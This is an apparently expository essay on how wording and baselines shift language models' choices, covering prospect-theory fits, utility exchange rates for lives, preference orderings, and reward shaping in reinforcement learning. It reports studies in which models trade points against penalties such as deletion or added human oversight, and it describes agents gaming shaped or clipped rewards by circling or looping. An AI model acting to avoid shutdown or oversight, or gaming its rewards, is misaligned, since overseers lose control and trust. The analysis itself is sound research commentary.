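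The split between reasoning and conversational models only partly carries over to advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which behaved almost like a payoff maximiser in Ge and colleagues' gambles, changed its recommendation in 32.56% of cases. GPT-4o-mini did so in 63.33%, and the other five models in 21.58% to 33.40%. With the conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 14.1%, compared with 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A question such as whether to sue a landlord has no payoff to maximise unless the model supplies one, so knowing how to calculate an average helps less.

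### Do models dislike losses more than they like gains?

Prospect theory explains human choices partly by loss aversion. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted the theory to seven language models' choices between lotteries. The lotteries involve different amounts of money and do not describe one outcome in two ways, so the study measures attitudes to gains and losses but does not test framing.

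The fitted functions value a gain of G at G^σ and a loss of L at −λ·L^σ, where λ is the loss multiplier. For an even chance of winning G or losing L, the two probability weights are equal and cancel out. An agent with these values accepts the bet when

G > L · λ^(1/σ)

The table applies this to a possible loss of $100, for the five models that met Wang and colleagues' standards for a reliable fit. The human estimates come from an earlier experiment with the same kind of lottery.

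| | Loss multiplier λ | Exponent σ | Smallest gain that makes up for an even chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.63 | 0.67 | about $420 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.00 | 0.45 | about $2,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 0.50 | about $227 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 0.60 | about $138 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.53 | about $35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 0.43 | less than one cent |

The last row is unlikely to reflect a real preference. Wang and colleagues treat such extreme values of λ as a sign of irregular choices, and GPT-5 Mini's estimate of exactly 4 may also reflect a limit of the fitting procedure. They also did not allow GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to calculate expected values, so these two models might respond to losses differently without that restriction. When Wang and colleagues replaced the percentages with phrases such as "highly likely", matched to how each model interpreted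 them, the estimates changed again.

Loss aversion varied in Bini and colleagues' study too. On a question designed to detect it, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the loss-averse answer in 88% of runs and Claude 3 Opus in 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never did. GPT-4 still reversed on the 1979 pair in every run. Both results are possible because the reversal depends on the curve of the value function, and the loss multiplier cancels out. Wang and colleagues' seven fitted functions all have exponents between 0.43 and 0.60, and all predict the human reversal on that pair. So a developer who found no loss aversion in a model could not conclude that it would give consistent answers to gain and loss versions of the same problem.

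### Why wording changes models' choices

Language models might have learned human reactions to gains and losses from text that people wrote. Several results fit this explanation. Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, including the 1979 pair. Payne found that the effect depended heavily on the subject of the story, and he suggests that models learn different habits from writing about sport, business and war.

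Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, without the story, and both models answered every time that the options were equal. This supports his view less than it seems to because, judging by o3's answers, the notation included a linear value function. That amounts to an instruction to compare the options only by their averages, so the right answer depended on arithmetic and not on any preference of the models' own.

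If the models were imitating people in general, their framing effects should be about as large as people's, and their choices should match human choices more closely than Ge and colleagues found. Some models may instead be repeating a famous result. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were much less sensitive to the wording once they had read more about the options, except in the outbreak scenario, which closely resembles the textbook disease problem. Excluding that scenario, the remaining gaps between wordings were 3 points or less. The outbreak scenario's explicit mention of deaths could also explain the exception, and the experiment can't separate this from its resemblance to the textbook problem.

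Another possibility is that the models fail to do the arithmetic. Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning, and the trained versions were consistently closer to the payoff maximiser. For example, the standard version of Qwen2.5 7B behaved like a conversational model and its mathematical version like a reasoning model. This is the best evidence on causes in these studies, because the paired models are otherwise so similar.

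But a lack of mathematical ability can't be the whole explanation. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models answered probability questions more accurately, but their answers to preference questions were less consistent with standard theory. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten probability questions and still reversed on the 1979 pair in every run, although it could surely have added 500 to 1,000. As with the human respondents, the difficulty seems to be in using the totals rather than computing them.

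Bini and colleagues suggest a third cause, training models on people's ratings of their answers. This training could reward human-like choices if raters like answers that match their own instincts. The paper did not test this, and Ge and colleagues' comparisons of open models are some evidence against it, since training stages other than mathematical reasoning seemed to have little effect.

Training models to please people might also make them respond to how worried a user sounds. A user who writes "there is a 40% chance this won't work" sounds more worried than one who writes "there is a 60% chance this will work". A response to that worry would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the loss wording moved advice towards "no". Telling the model that a coin toss had decided the wording would help to test this explanation.

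### What makes the choices more stable

In the most effective remedy in these experiments, Zhang and colleagues rewrote each prompt to give both the chance of success and the chance of failure in a standard form. For the three models they tested, the share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.20% to 6.68%, about the rate at which answers differed when the same prompt was repeated. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them reduced the share only to 22.83%.

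The standard form was partly bound to succeed, because a model has little to react to once both users' questions state the probabilities in the same way. The complete descriptions in DeKay's experiment left some of the effect, but his two versions still used different words, and a standard form removes that difference too. The form makes advice consistent but no better, because a model can give the same bad advice to everyone.

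Telling a model to be rational has less effect. Across Bini and colleagues' twelve models, the rational-investor prompt raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. When they added a summary of the 1979 paper's findings and a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, the share of rational answers to three questions based on prospect theory was about 29 points lower than with the investor prompt alone. The reminder of how people answered may have influenced the models more than the warning did.

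Ge and colleagues found that models were typically closest to the payoff maximiser when they had to justify their choice in one sentence, and further from it when the prompt asked for a mathematical explanation or none at all.

More information about the options can also reduce the framing effect, but the results vary by model. Chandramouli and Gernand let models choose and read up to four short cards about topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap between the gain and loss wordings fell from 62 points without cards to 4 points with four. Qwen3's fell from 69 to 2 points with two cards, but rose to 10 with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 points with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under the gain wording, so anything that made them favour it more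 would narrow the gap, even if they remained just as sensitive to the wording.

A standard form for describing outcomes would state the starting amount, the change and the total, for example "The town has 20 beds, gains 5 and ends with 25". But a user who asks about "five more beds" may not have said how many the town has. A system that guessed the number could make its answers more consistent but base them on a false premise.

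## Utility functions fitted to language models' stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They didn't specify a baseline, so the models had to infer one. In the prompt, the options are described as "observations about the state of the world", and the model must pick the "implied state of the world" it would prefer. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers.

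The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest, the estimated chance that three sampled outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The question in the prompt is about states, but many of the outcomes are changes. Of the 20 examples in the paper, seven begin with "You receive", followed by $10, a horse or a furnished apartment, for example. None gives a total, such as "you have $510". To compare the implied states, a model would first have to assume how much money it already had. The implied state is even harder to work out for "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". If the rate is now 20%, it could fall to 18% or 10%, depending on whether the 10% means a tenth of the rate or ten percentage points.

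A model could judge a change directly, without working out the resulting total. Its choices wouldn't show this, because each outcome was described in only one form. A good fit shows that the model ranks these descriptions consistently, which it could do by valuing either changes or totals.

A test with gambles also doesn't show whether a model values outcomes as changes or as totals. Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utility of "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" matched the average utility of its two outcomes, and found that the match improved with scale. An agent that ignored its wealth and scored every gain by its square root would pass this test perfectly. It would value the gamble at 5, the average of 10 and 0, whether it owned nothing or a million dollars.

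To test robustness, Mazeika and colleagues reworded the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, translated them into six other languages, altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The fitted utilities correlated highly throughout. But every version still described "You receive $10" as a change, so these checks don't show whether preferences keep their order when outcomes are described as totals.

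### What the logarithm counts

The utilities do contain a clue about what the models were valuing. To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as 10, 100 or 1,000 people saved, and fitted a curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity, a is the slope, and b is the utility of a single unit, since ln(1) = 0. Each good has its own a and b. The curve often fits very closely, and Mazeika and colleagues leave out goods for which it doesn't.

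With this curve, multiplying N by ten always adds a·ln(10) ≈ 2.30a to the utility. Going from 10 people saved to 100 therefore adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the first step saves 90 more people and the second saves 900. A logarithm of the total number of people alive would behave very differently, as the table shows for a = 1 and a country where a million people will be alive if nobody is saved.

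| People saved | Increase in ln(N) | Increase in ln(1,000,000 + N) |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 100 | 2.30 | 0.00009 |
| From 100 to 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.00090 |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.00895 |

In the last column each step counts almost ten times as much as the one before, just as it saves ten times as many people. Over this range the logarithm of the total is nearly a straight line. A close fit to ln(N) is therefore evidence that the model counts from a baseline at which nobody has been saved, and doesn't count the living. (It may also say more about numbers than about lives. Each step adds one digit, and a model might respond to the length of the number.)

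The curve works only for the quantities that the questions cover, which start well above zero. It can't describe the baseline, because ln(N) falls without limit as N approaches zero. The formula would therefore make saving nobody infinitely bad.

For goods X and Y with the same slope a, setting the two curves equal gives the exchange rate

N_X / N_Y = exp((b_Y − b_X) / a)

The exchange rate between X and Y is the same at every scale if their slopes are equal, but depends on the amounts if the slopes differ. For example, if X has a slope of 1, Y has a slope of 1.2 and both have the same intercept b, ten units of Y are worth about 16 of X, but 1,000 units of Y are worth about 3,980 of X.

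The slope is in the denominator of an exponent, so it has a large effect on the exchange rate. If b is 0.5 higher for Y than for X, one unit of Y is worth 2.7 units of X when the slope is 0.5, and 12.2 units when the slope is 0.2. A rate of twelve lives to one may therefore reflect a strong preference between two groups, or only weak sensitivity to how many people are saved.

Moving the baseline changes the trade-offs. Suppose a model's utility is ln(N) for saving N patients in the north and ln(N) + ln(3) for saving N patients in the south, so that one southern patient is worth three northern ones. Given a choice between saving 60 northern patients and saving 30 southern ones, the model chooses the southern patients, because ln(30) + ln(3) = ln(90), which is more than ln(60).

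Now suppose a health programme already saves 100 patients in each region, and the model applies the same curves to the totals and adds them up. Its options are 160 northern and 100 southern patients, or 100 northern and 130 southern ones. The ln(3) appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves

ln(160) + ln(100) > ln(100) + ln(130)

So the model chooses the 60 northern patients. When outcomes are described as totals, the value of saving one more patient depends on how many the programme already saves in that region, and the constant that made southerners worth three times as much no longer has any effect. If the programme already saved 300 northern and 100 southern patients, one more southerner would again count for about three northerners, but this time because the programme already saved a third as many patients in the south.

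This example assumes that the model adds the two regions' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their curves to options that mention one good at a time, so we can't tell from their data whether a model would do that.

### Stating what happens to both groups

In the published exchange rates, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly 10 American lives, and one atheist's life as much as roughly 10 Christian lives. A critic in an online discussion of the paper reran these experiments with the released code and got lower but still large rates of 6.2 and 5.9.

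The critic then changed the prompt so that each option included the fate of both groups. The original prompt offers a choice such as "600 Christians are saved" or "500 Muslims are saved". In the new prompt, the first option also includes the deaths of the 500 Muslims, and the second includes the deaths of the 600 Christians. The table shows the critic's results for GPT-4o as the value of one life from each group, relative to a Japanese life in the first three rows and to an atheist's life in the others.

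| Group | Original prompt | Both groups stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Atheist | 1 | 1 |
| Christian | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life, and from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives per atheist life. The groups stayed in the same order. The critic was unsure whether noise could explain the remaining differences.

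One possible reason for the drop is that the new prompt made the model more sensitive to the numbers. This would steepen the slope and shrink the logarithm of every exchange rate by the same proportion. That explanation fits the nationalities well, since the logarithms for Nigeria and the United States both shrank by about 70%. It fits the religions poorly, because the logarithm shrank by less than half for Muslims but by about four fifths for Christians.

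The critic's explanation is that the model treats each option as news. A report that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is good news, because malaria is common there. The same report about someone in the United States is less clearly good, because it suggests that Americans have started catching malaria. A model could therefore prefer the report about Nigeria without valuing Americans less.

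A little algebra shows why the new prompt would remove such an effect. Let r be the value of rescuing a group and i the value of learning that its members were ill. The original prompt compares

r_X + i_X with r_Y + i_Y

In the new prompt both options reveal that both groups were ill, so the comparison becomes

r_X + i_X + i_Y with r_Y + i_Y + i_X

The two i terms now appear on both sides and cancel. This leaves the difference between the rescues, including the model's disutility for the deaths that each rescue prevents.

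The paper's first author replied that he and his colleagues had meant the prompts to work roughly this way. They wanted the model to compare the states implied by two pieces of news, each relative to an assumed baseline, and didn't intend the options to exclude each other. He wouldn't expect the same utilities from a prompt that makes the options mutually exclusive, because it implies different states. He also said that forthcoming results showed exchange rates moving much closer to 1 when models reasoned first, and he agreed that the models don't contain a single utility function.

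The first author has a point about equivalence, since two prompts that imply different states can produce different choices without violating description invariance. But the same point undermines the claim that the results show how much the models value human lives. If the utilities measure news relative to a baseline, a low figure for the United States may come from the baseline. He still thought it fair to say that the models value lives from one country above those from another.

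He also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply, because the prompts mention only "terminal illness", which occurs everywhere, and that describing two groups of terminally ill patients already suggests a choice between them. The critic answered that, if the original prompt had made that choice clear, stating it explicitly should not have reduced the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. That seems right. Either the two prompts mean the same thing to GPT-4o, and its exchange rates depend heavily on wording, or they mean different things, and the original rates don't measure how it would choose between two groups when only one can be saved.

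Nobody in the exchange reported asking GPT-4o how it interpreted the alternative. A tester could ask in a separate conversation what happens to the Japanese patients if the American patients are saved. If GPT-4o gave the same answer for both prompts, the drop would be a framing effect.

The critic also reported that GPT-4o-mini once preferred $30 to saving a life with a probability of 68%, and that its explanation treated the life as outside its control. This is weaker evidence because the model almost always saved the life when the first author tried the same prompt, and the critic's later attempts varied between the two results. In the fitted utilities, nearly all sums of money ranked below the lives.

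Some oddities in such utilities come from the fitting itself. The critic noticed that the fit sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, but found that models ordered such pairs correctly when asked directly. The choice of baseline can't explain the error, because $800,000 is both the larger change and the larger total. The likely cause is that the method compares only a sample of pairs, about 2n·log(n) for n outcomes according to the first author. With natural logarithms, that is roughly 6,200 of the 124,750 possible pairs among 500 outcomes.

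The critic's results rest on one rerun with two older models, and neither prompt says how many Americans or Japanese will be alive afterwards. The dispute is therefore about whether to state the alternative, much like the complete versions of the disease problem, and not about changes versus totals. The rerun does show that a model can keep the order of a few groups while its exchange rates shrink several-fold. With a fall from 6.2 to 1.7 Americans per Japanese person, the choice between rescuing three Americans and rescuing one Japanese person would reverse.

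### One ordering or several

A fitted utility function also assumes that the model has a single ordering of the options. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city had more people, and which isotope had the longer half-life.

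The test checks whether a model that picks A over B and B over C at least half the time also picks A over C at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. For nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule more than random noise around a single ordering would explain. The violations remained when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed.

The rule is stricter than the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use. The rule holds if every outcome has the same variance, but their model gives each outcome its own. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The model then predicts that A is chosen over B 62% of the time, B over C 99% of the time, and A over C only 74% of the time. These rates break the rule, even though the average utilities give a single ordering.

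No single set of utilities can reproduce a cycle among majority choices, even if each item has its own variance. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the model has several orderings and draws one of them each time it answers. Three orderings are enough to make a cycle. Suppose a model uses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B equally often, with the best item first. It will pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, although every single answer comes from a consistent ordering. If π_k is the probability of using ordering k, then

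P(A over B) = π_1·P_1(A over B) + π_2·P_2(A over B) + …

A framing effect could arise in the same way. Suppose a model chooses the hospital beds over the ambulance 90% of the time when it uses one ordering and 10% of the time when it uses another. If it uses the first ordering for 70% of its answers when outcomes are described as totals, it chooses the beds 66% of the time. If that share falls to 30% when outcomes are described as changes, it chooses the beds 34% of the time. The model's usual choice reverses even though neither ordering has changed. Chawla and colleagues did not compare changes with totals, so this is only a possibility.

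In most cases, the mixture of orderings predicted choices on held-out pairs as well as or better than a single Bradley–Terry ordering. The comparison did not include a Thurstonian model, which is the kind Mazeika and colleagues used, so the mixture's advantage over their utilities might be smaller. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found effectively one ordering, so the mixture wasn't needed. Google's Gemma 4 31B had one ordering for the moral dilemmas, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had nearly five, close to the maximum the fit allowed.

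A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models produced more than one ordering of cities by population, though only one is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. A test of changes and totals could also produce several orderings that don't reflect different values if a model is unsure of a baseline and guesses it differently from one answer to the next.

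### Trade-offs and consistency

Researchers can also look for a utility function by increasing the penalty attached to an option and recording when a model stops choosing it. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models to pick 1, 2 or 3 in a game that awards that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought the model a penalty rated from 0 to 10, such as less computing capacity, more human oversight or deletion. In one version, picking 2 gave the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at each of the 11 levels.

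Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%) met the standard for coherent trade-offs, and 26 (54.2%) showed no trade-off. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 8.3%, which matches only the four cases in which the model switched at a threshold. The fifth changed gradually.)

These figures probably understate how consistent the models were. A model counted as coherent only if its share of 3s never reversed direction between levels 0 and 10. With 50 answers per level, a share near one half varies by about seven percentage points by chance, so a steady decline can easily contain one step in the wrong direction. GPT-4o's answers about restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 points across the levels, yet Mikaelson and colleagues classed this as a weak trade-off with an unstable pattern.

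A model that always picks 3, and so never gives up the points, may also have a perfectly stable ordering. It may rank points above everything else on offer, since the prompt gives maximising points as the goal of the game. Claude 3 Opus always or nearly always picked 3 for most of the consequences. The study is better evidence that models respond to few of these consequences than that their preferences are inconsistent.

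Most of the penalties are changes from a state that the prompt doesn't describe. A model that reads about a reduction in its computing capacity isn't told how much capacity it has, so even a smooth trade-off would show how it values the reduction, not the capacity that remains. Level 0 gives a partial reference point because it should mean no penalty. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points at level 0 and avoided deletion at every higher level, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them until about the middle of the scale.

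### Adding tasks together

If a utility function measures changes from a baseline, the value of two changes together can be compared with the sum of their separate values. An experiment with GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 made this comparison using twelve tasks. Some were pleasant, such as designing a whimsical sea creature, and others were harmful, such as planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The models chose first between single tasks and then between sequences of two. A Bradley–Terry model converted these choices into ratings, with the option "Do nothing" fixed at zero.

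A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its tasks' ratings, but far from perfectly. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated "Do nothing" below many single tasks but above sequences of the same tasks. This couldn't happen if the ratings added up and "Do nothing" counted as zero, since positive numbers can't have a negative sum. The model may prefer one task to none, but none to two, as someone in a cold room may want three degrees of warming but not six. The value of a second task would then depend on the total amount of work as well as on the task itself.

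For single tasks, each rating had the same sign in both models and in both answer formats, free text and a structured format that forced a choice. The size of the ratings often differed between formats, so the coarse pattern was more stable than the magnitudes, as with the exchange rates for lives. However, whether a rating was positive or negative depended on the decision to treat "Do nothing" as the zero point.

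Additivity offers a way to find a zero without naming a neutral option. Suppose the neutral point lies at z on the fitted scale, and that values measured from z add up. If r_AB is the rating of doing A and then B, on the same scale as the ratings of the single tasks, then

r_AB − z = (r_A − z) + (r_B − z)

z = r_A + r_B − r_AB

If A has a rating of 3, B a rating of 2 and the sequence of both a rating of 4, the neutral point is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. If the same calculation on other pairs gives results that differ by more than noise, the values aren't additive and the method gives no single neutral point.

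### Where a good experience begins

The zero point matters most when researchers want to say that an outcome is good or bad for a model, not just better or worse than another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project (2026) does this for conversations. According to Williams (2026) in *Do bots feel bad?*, the researchers placed two transcripts in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, asked which "made you more happy / less sad", and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. They call the result experienced utility, meaning the quality of an experience as the subject lives through it, although they take no position on whether the models are conscious.

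Comparisons alone can't determine the zero point of a utility scale, because the predicted choices depend only on differences in utility. Williams notes that the project therefore adds a technique for locating an absolute zero.

Any technique for setting the zero point needs further information, and the obvious sources all assume a baseline. If zero is the rating of "Do nothing", the baseline is having no task. If it is the middle of a happiness scale, the baseline is whatever the model takes "neither happy nor unhappy" to mean. If it comes from adding experiences together, the baseline is the absence of the extra experience. These could be three different points. For example, a dull conversation might be better than none but still fall below the middle of the happiness scale.

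The Center for AI Safety reports scores from +2.30, for positive personal reflection, to −1.63, for users who try to make the model break its rules. Several kinds of conversation score close to zero, including legal and compliance tasks (+0.13), nonsensical input (−0.04) and writing bad news (−0.12). Raising the zero point by 0.2 would class legal and compliance tasks as bad experiences, and lowering it by 0.2 would class nonsensical input and writing bad news as good ones, but neither shift would change the order of the scores.

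Comparisons between models are more vulnerable to this problem. The project's index is the share of conversations that are not confidently negative for a model, and larger models score lower than smaller ones from the same developer. Suppose two models rank the same 100 conversations identically, but the zero point is just above the worst 30 for one and just above the worst 40 for the other. Ignoring uncertainty, they score 70% and 60%. The second model looks less happy, even though both would make the same choice between any two of the conversations.

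The researchers also asked each model to rate single conversations from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). Across 42 models, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the utilities from comparisons. Williams doubts that either measure separates pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, judgments of value or role-play. The correlation also doesn't test whether the utilities' zero point is in the right place, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A more direct check would count how often a conversation with a positive utility also gets a rating above 4, the middle of the scale.

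## Rewarding changes and rewarding totals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to another state and receives a number called a reward. Training favours behaviour with a high return, the sum of the rewards collected. Many designers apply a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

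Let φ(s) be the total in state s, such as the number of hospital beds in a town. A designer who wants more beds can reward the agent at every step with either the new total, φ(next), or the change, φ(next) − φ(current).

Suppose a town with no beds is considering two three-year plans. The early plan opens eight beds in the first year and then stops, so the totals, including the starting total, are 0, 8, 8, 8. The late plan opens ten beds in the third year, so its totals are 0, 0, 0, 10. Rewarding each year's change gives the late plan 10 and the early plan 8, while rewarding each year's total gives the early plan 24 and the late plan 10. The order reverses even though both plans start from the same baseline and their outcomes are certain.

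Without discounting, the changes along any path add up to a simple difference:

[φ(s_1) − φ(s_0)] + [φ(s_2) − φ(s_1)] + … + [φ(s_N) − φ(s_{N−1})] = φ(s_N) − φ(s_0)

When changes are summed, each total in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Paths from the same start therefore rank only by where they end under this telescoping sum. Summed totals don't cancel, because each bed adds to the reward every year it stays open.

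The two rewards set different goals, so this reversal isn't a framing effect. One reward counts the beds at the end, the other counts bed-years of care, and a council could reasonably want either.

### When discounting makes the two agree

With discounting and an endless horizon, the conflict disappears. Let T be the discounted sum of totals and C the discounted sum of changes:

T = φ(s_1) + γφ(s_2) + γ²φ(s_3) + …

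C = [φ(s_1) − φ(s_0)] + γ[φ(s_2) − φ(s_1)] + γ²[φ(s_3) − φ(s_2)] + …

The terms with a plus sign in C add up to T. The terms with a minus sign add up to φ(s_0) + γφ(s_1) + γ²φ(s_2) + …, which is φ(s_0) + γT. Subtracting gives

C = −φ(s_0) + (1 − γ)T

The first term is the same for every path from a given start, and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the higher T also has the higher C. The identity holds for each path, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

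If a bed opens and never closes, rewarding changes gives a single reward of 1 when it opens. Rewarding totals gives a reward of 1 every year forever, which has a discounted value of 1/(1 − γ) on the day the bed opens, where γ is the annual discount factor.

The derivation assumes that φ is bounded, so that both sums are finite and distant totals fade away. It also assumes that the path never ends. If it stops after N steps, one more term remains:

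C = −φ(s_0) + (1 − γ)T + γ^N·φ(s_N)

The table applies this to the two plans. In the endless versions, the town keeps its third-year total for ever.

| | Changes: early plan | Changes: late plan | Totals: early plan | Totals: late plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, no discounting | 8 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Three years, γ = 0.9 | 8 | 8.1 | 21.68 | 8.1 |
| Endless, γ = 0.9 | 8 | 8.1 | 80 | 81 |
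| Endless, γ = 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 40 | 32 |

The second row shows that discounting alone doesn't remove the conflict. The three-year example doesn't meet the assumption of an endless horizon. Because the count stops after three years, rewarding totals counts the late plan's ten beds for only one year, while rewarding changes gives them full credit no matter how few years remain.

The designer can restore the agreement by charging for the beds when the episode ends, as if the total then fell to zero. With γ = 0.9, the changes then add up to about 2.17 for the early plan and 0.81 for the late one, exactly a tenth of their discounted totals. (Without discounting this remedy is useless, because the changes would add up to zero for both plans.)

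### Adding changes to another reward

Designers often reward changes as hints rather than as the goal. If an agent earns a reward only when it reaches a distant goal, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it drove in circles around the starting point.

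Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short chain of states. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, 100 for reaching the goal, and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then yields 2 and a step back −1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, it can collect more than 100 by never reaching the goal. If each step back also carries a penalty of 3, a round trip loses 2 and the agent heads for the goal.

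Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. A designer can add

F = γφ(next) − φ(current)

to any task reward without changing which policies are best. The function φ, which they call a potential, can be any function of the state. Discounting F along an endless path and adding it up gives −φ(s_0), again because everything in between cancels. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that single steps around a loop may still earn a positive shaping reward. But the loop can't raise the agent's discounted shaping return, which is the same for every policy.

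The γ in front of φ(next) is easy to overlook. A plain change differs from F by a fraction of the new total:

φ(next) − φ(current) = F + (1 − γ)φ(next)

Adding plain changes to a task reward therefore also gives the agent a small reward at each step, proportional to its total. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent starts in a state with φ = 50. It can stay there forever and receive no task reward, or move to a state with φ = 0 that gives a task reward of 0.3 at every step.

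| Reward | Return from staying | Return from moving |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0 | 30 |
| Task reward plus φ(next) − φ(current) | 0 | −20 |
| Task reward plus γφ(next) − φ(current) | −50 | −20 |

When rewarded for plain changes, the agent stays put, because moving loses it 50 points and the task reward adds only 30. With the correction, staying loses half a point at every step, which also adds up to 50 in the long run, so moving is better by 30, as it is under the task reward alone. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which used a language model to write reward functions, acknowledges that these functions do not enforce this correction and so carry no guarantee.

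Shaping lowers every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, φ(s_0), so *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the order of returns as unchanged for all policies, not only the best one. But shaping can change the ranking of starting states. If one state has a value of 10 and φ = 8, while another has a value of 5 and φ = 0, their values after shaping are 2 and 5. An agent that could choose its starting state would then switch from the first to the second, because it would be comparing changes from different baselines.

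Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other reward added to transitions can change the best policy in some environment, unless it only rescales the original reward by a positive factor. A designer who knows more about the environment can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task.

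Shaping can speed up learning even when it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with φ as its estimate of how good each state is. Bahrpeyma notes that the two agents behave identically only if their choices depend on differences between action values, and that the equivalence may fail with complex function approximators such as neural networks.

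### What breaks the equivalence in practice

These results apply to sums of unaltered rewards, but training often alters rewards before adding them up, commonly by clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond some limit. If the designer caps every change at 5, the early and late plans in the three-year example both earn 5 without discounting, so the rewards don't distinguish eight beds from ten. If she sets negative changes to zero, an agent can open and close the same five beds forever and earn 5 each time they reopen, similar to the bicycle example, where riding in circles earned rewards.

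Even when both gains and losses are clipped at 5, an agent can earn reward without any net change. If it opens four beds, opens four more and then closes all eight at once, it earns 4 + 4 − 5 = 3 and has the same number of beds open as at the start.

A concave reward, which adds less for each further unit, causes a similar problem when the designer applies it to single changes. Suppose the reward for each change is the square root of the number of beds opened. Opening three beds a year for three years earns 3·√3 ≈ 5.2, while opening ten beds at once earns only √10 ≈ 3.2, so the agent prefers nine beds opened in stages to ten opened together. If the penalty for closing beds is the square root of the number closed, the agent can also gain a net reward of 6 by opening nine beds one at a time (+9) and closing them together (−3).

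Prospect theory's value function also has this diminishing sensitivity, but its heavier weight on losses offers some protection. With the 1992 parameters, the trick yields a net reward only if the agent opens more than about 860 beds one at a time before closing them all at once.

Applying the curve to the totals before taking the difference avoids the problem. The reward √φ(next) − √φ(current) still telescopes, because √φ is also a function of the state. Without discounting, it ranks ten beds above nine however they arrive.

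Further conflicts arise when the agent can affect an episode's length. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending. An agent that earns the total at each step has a reason to delay finishing when the total is positive and to finish early when it is negative.

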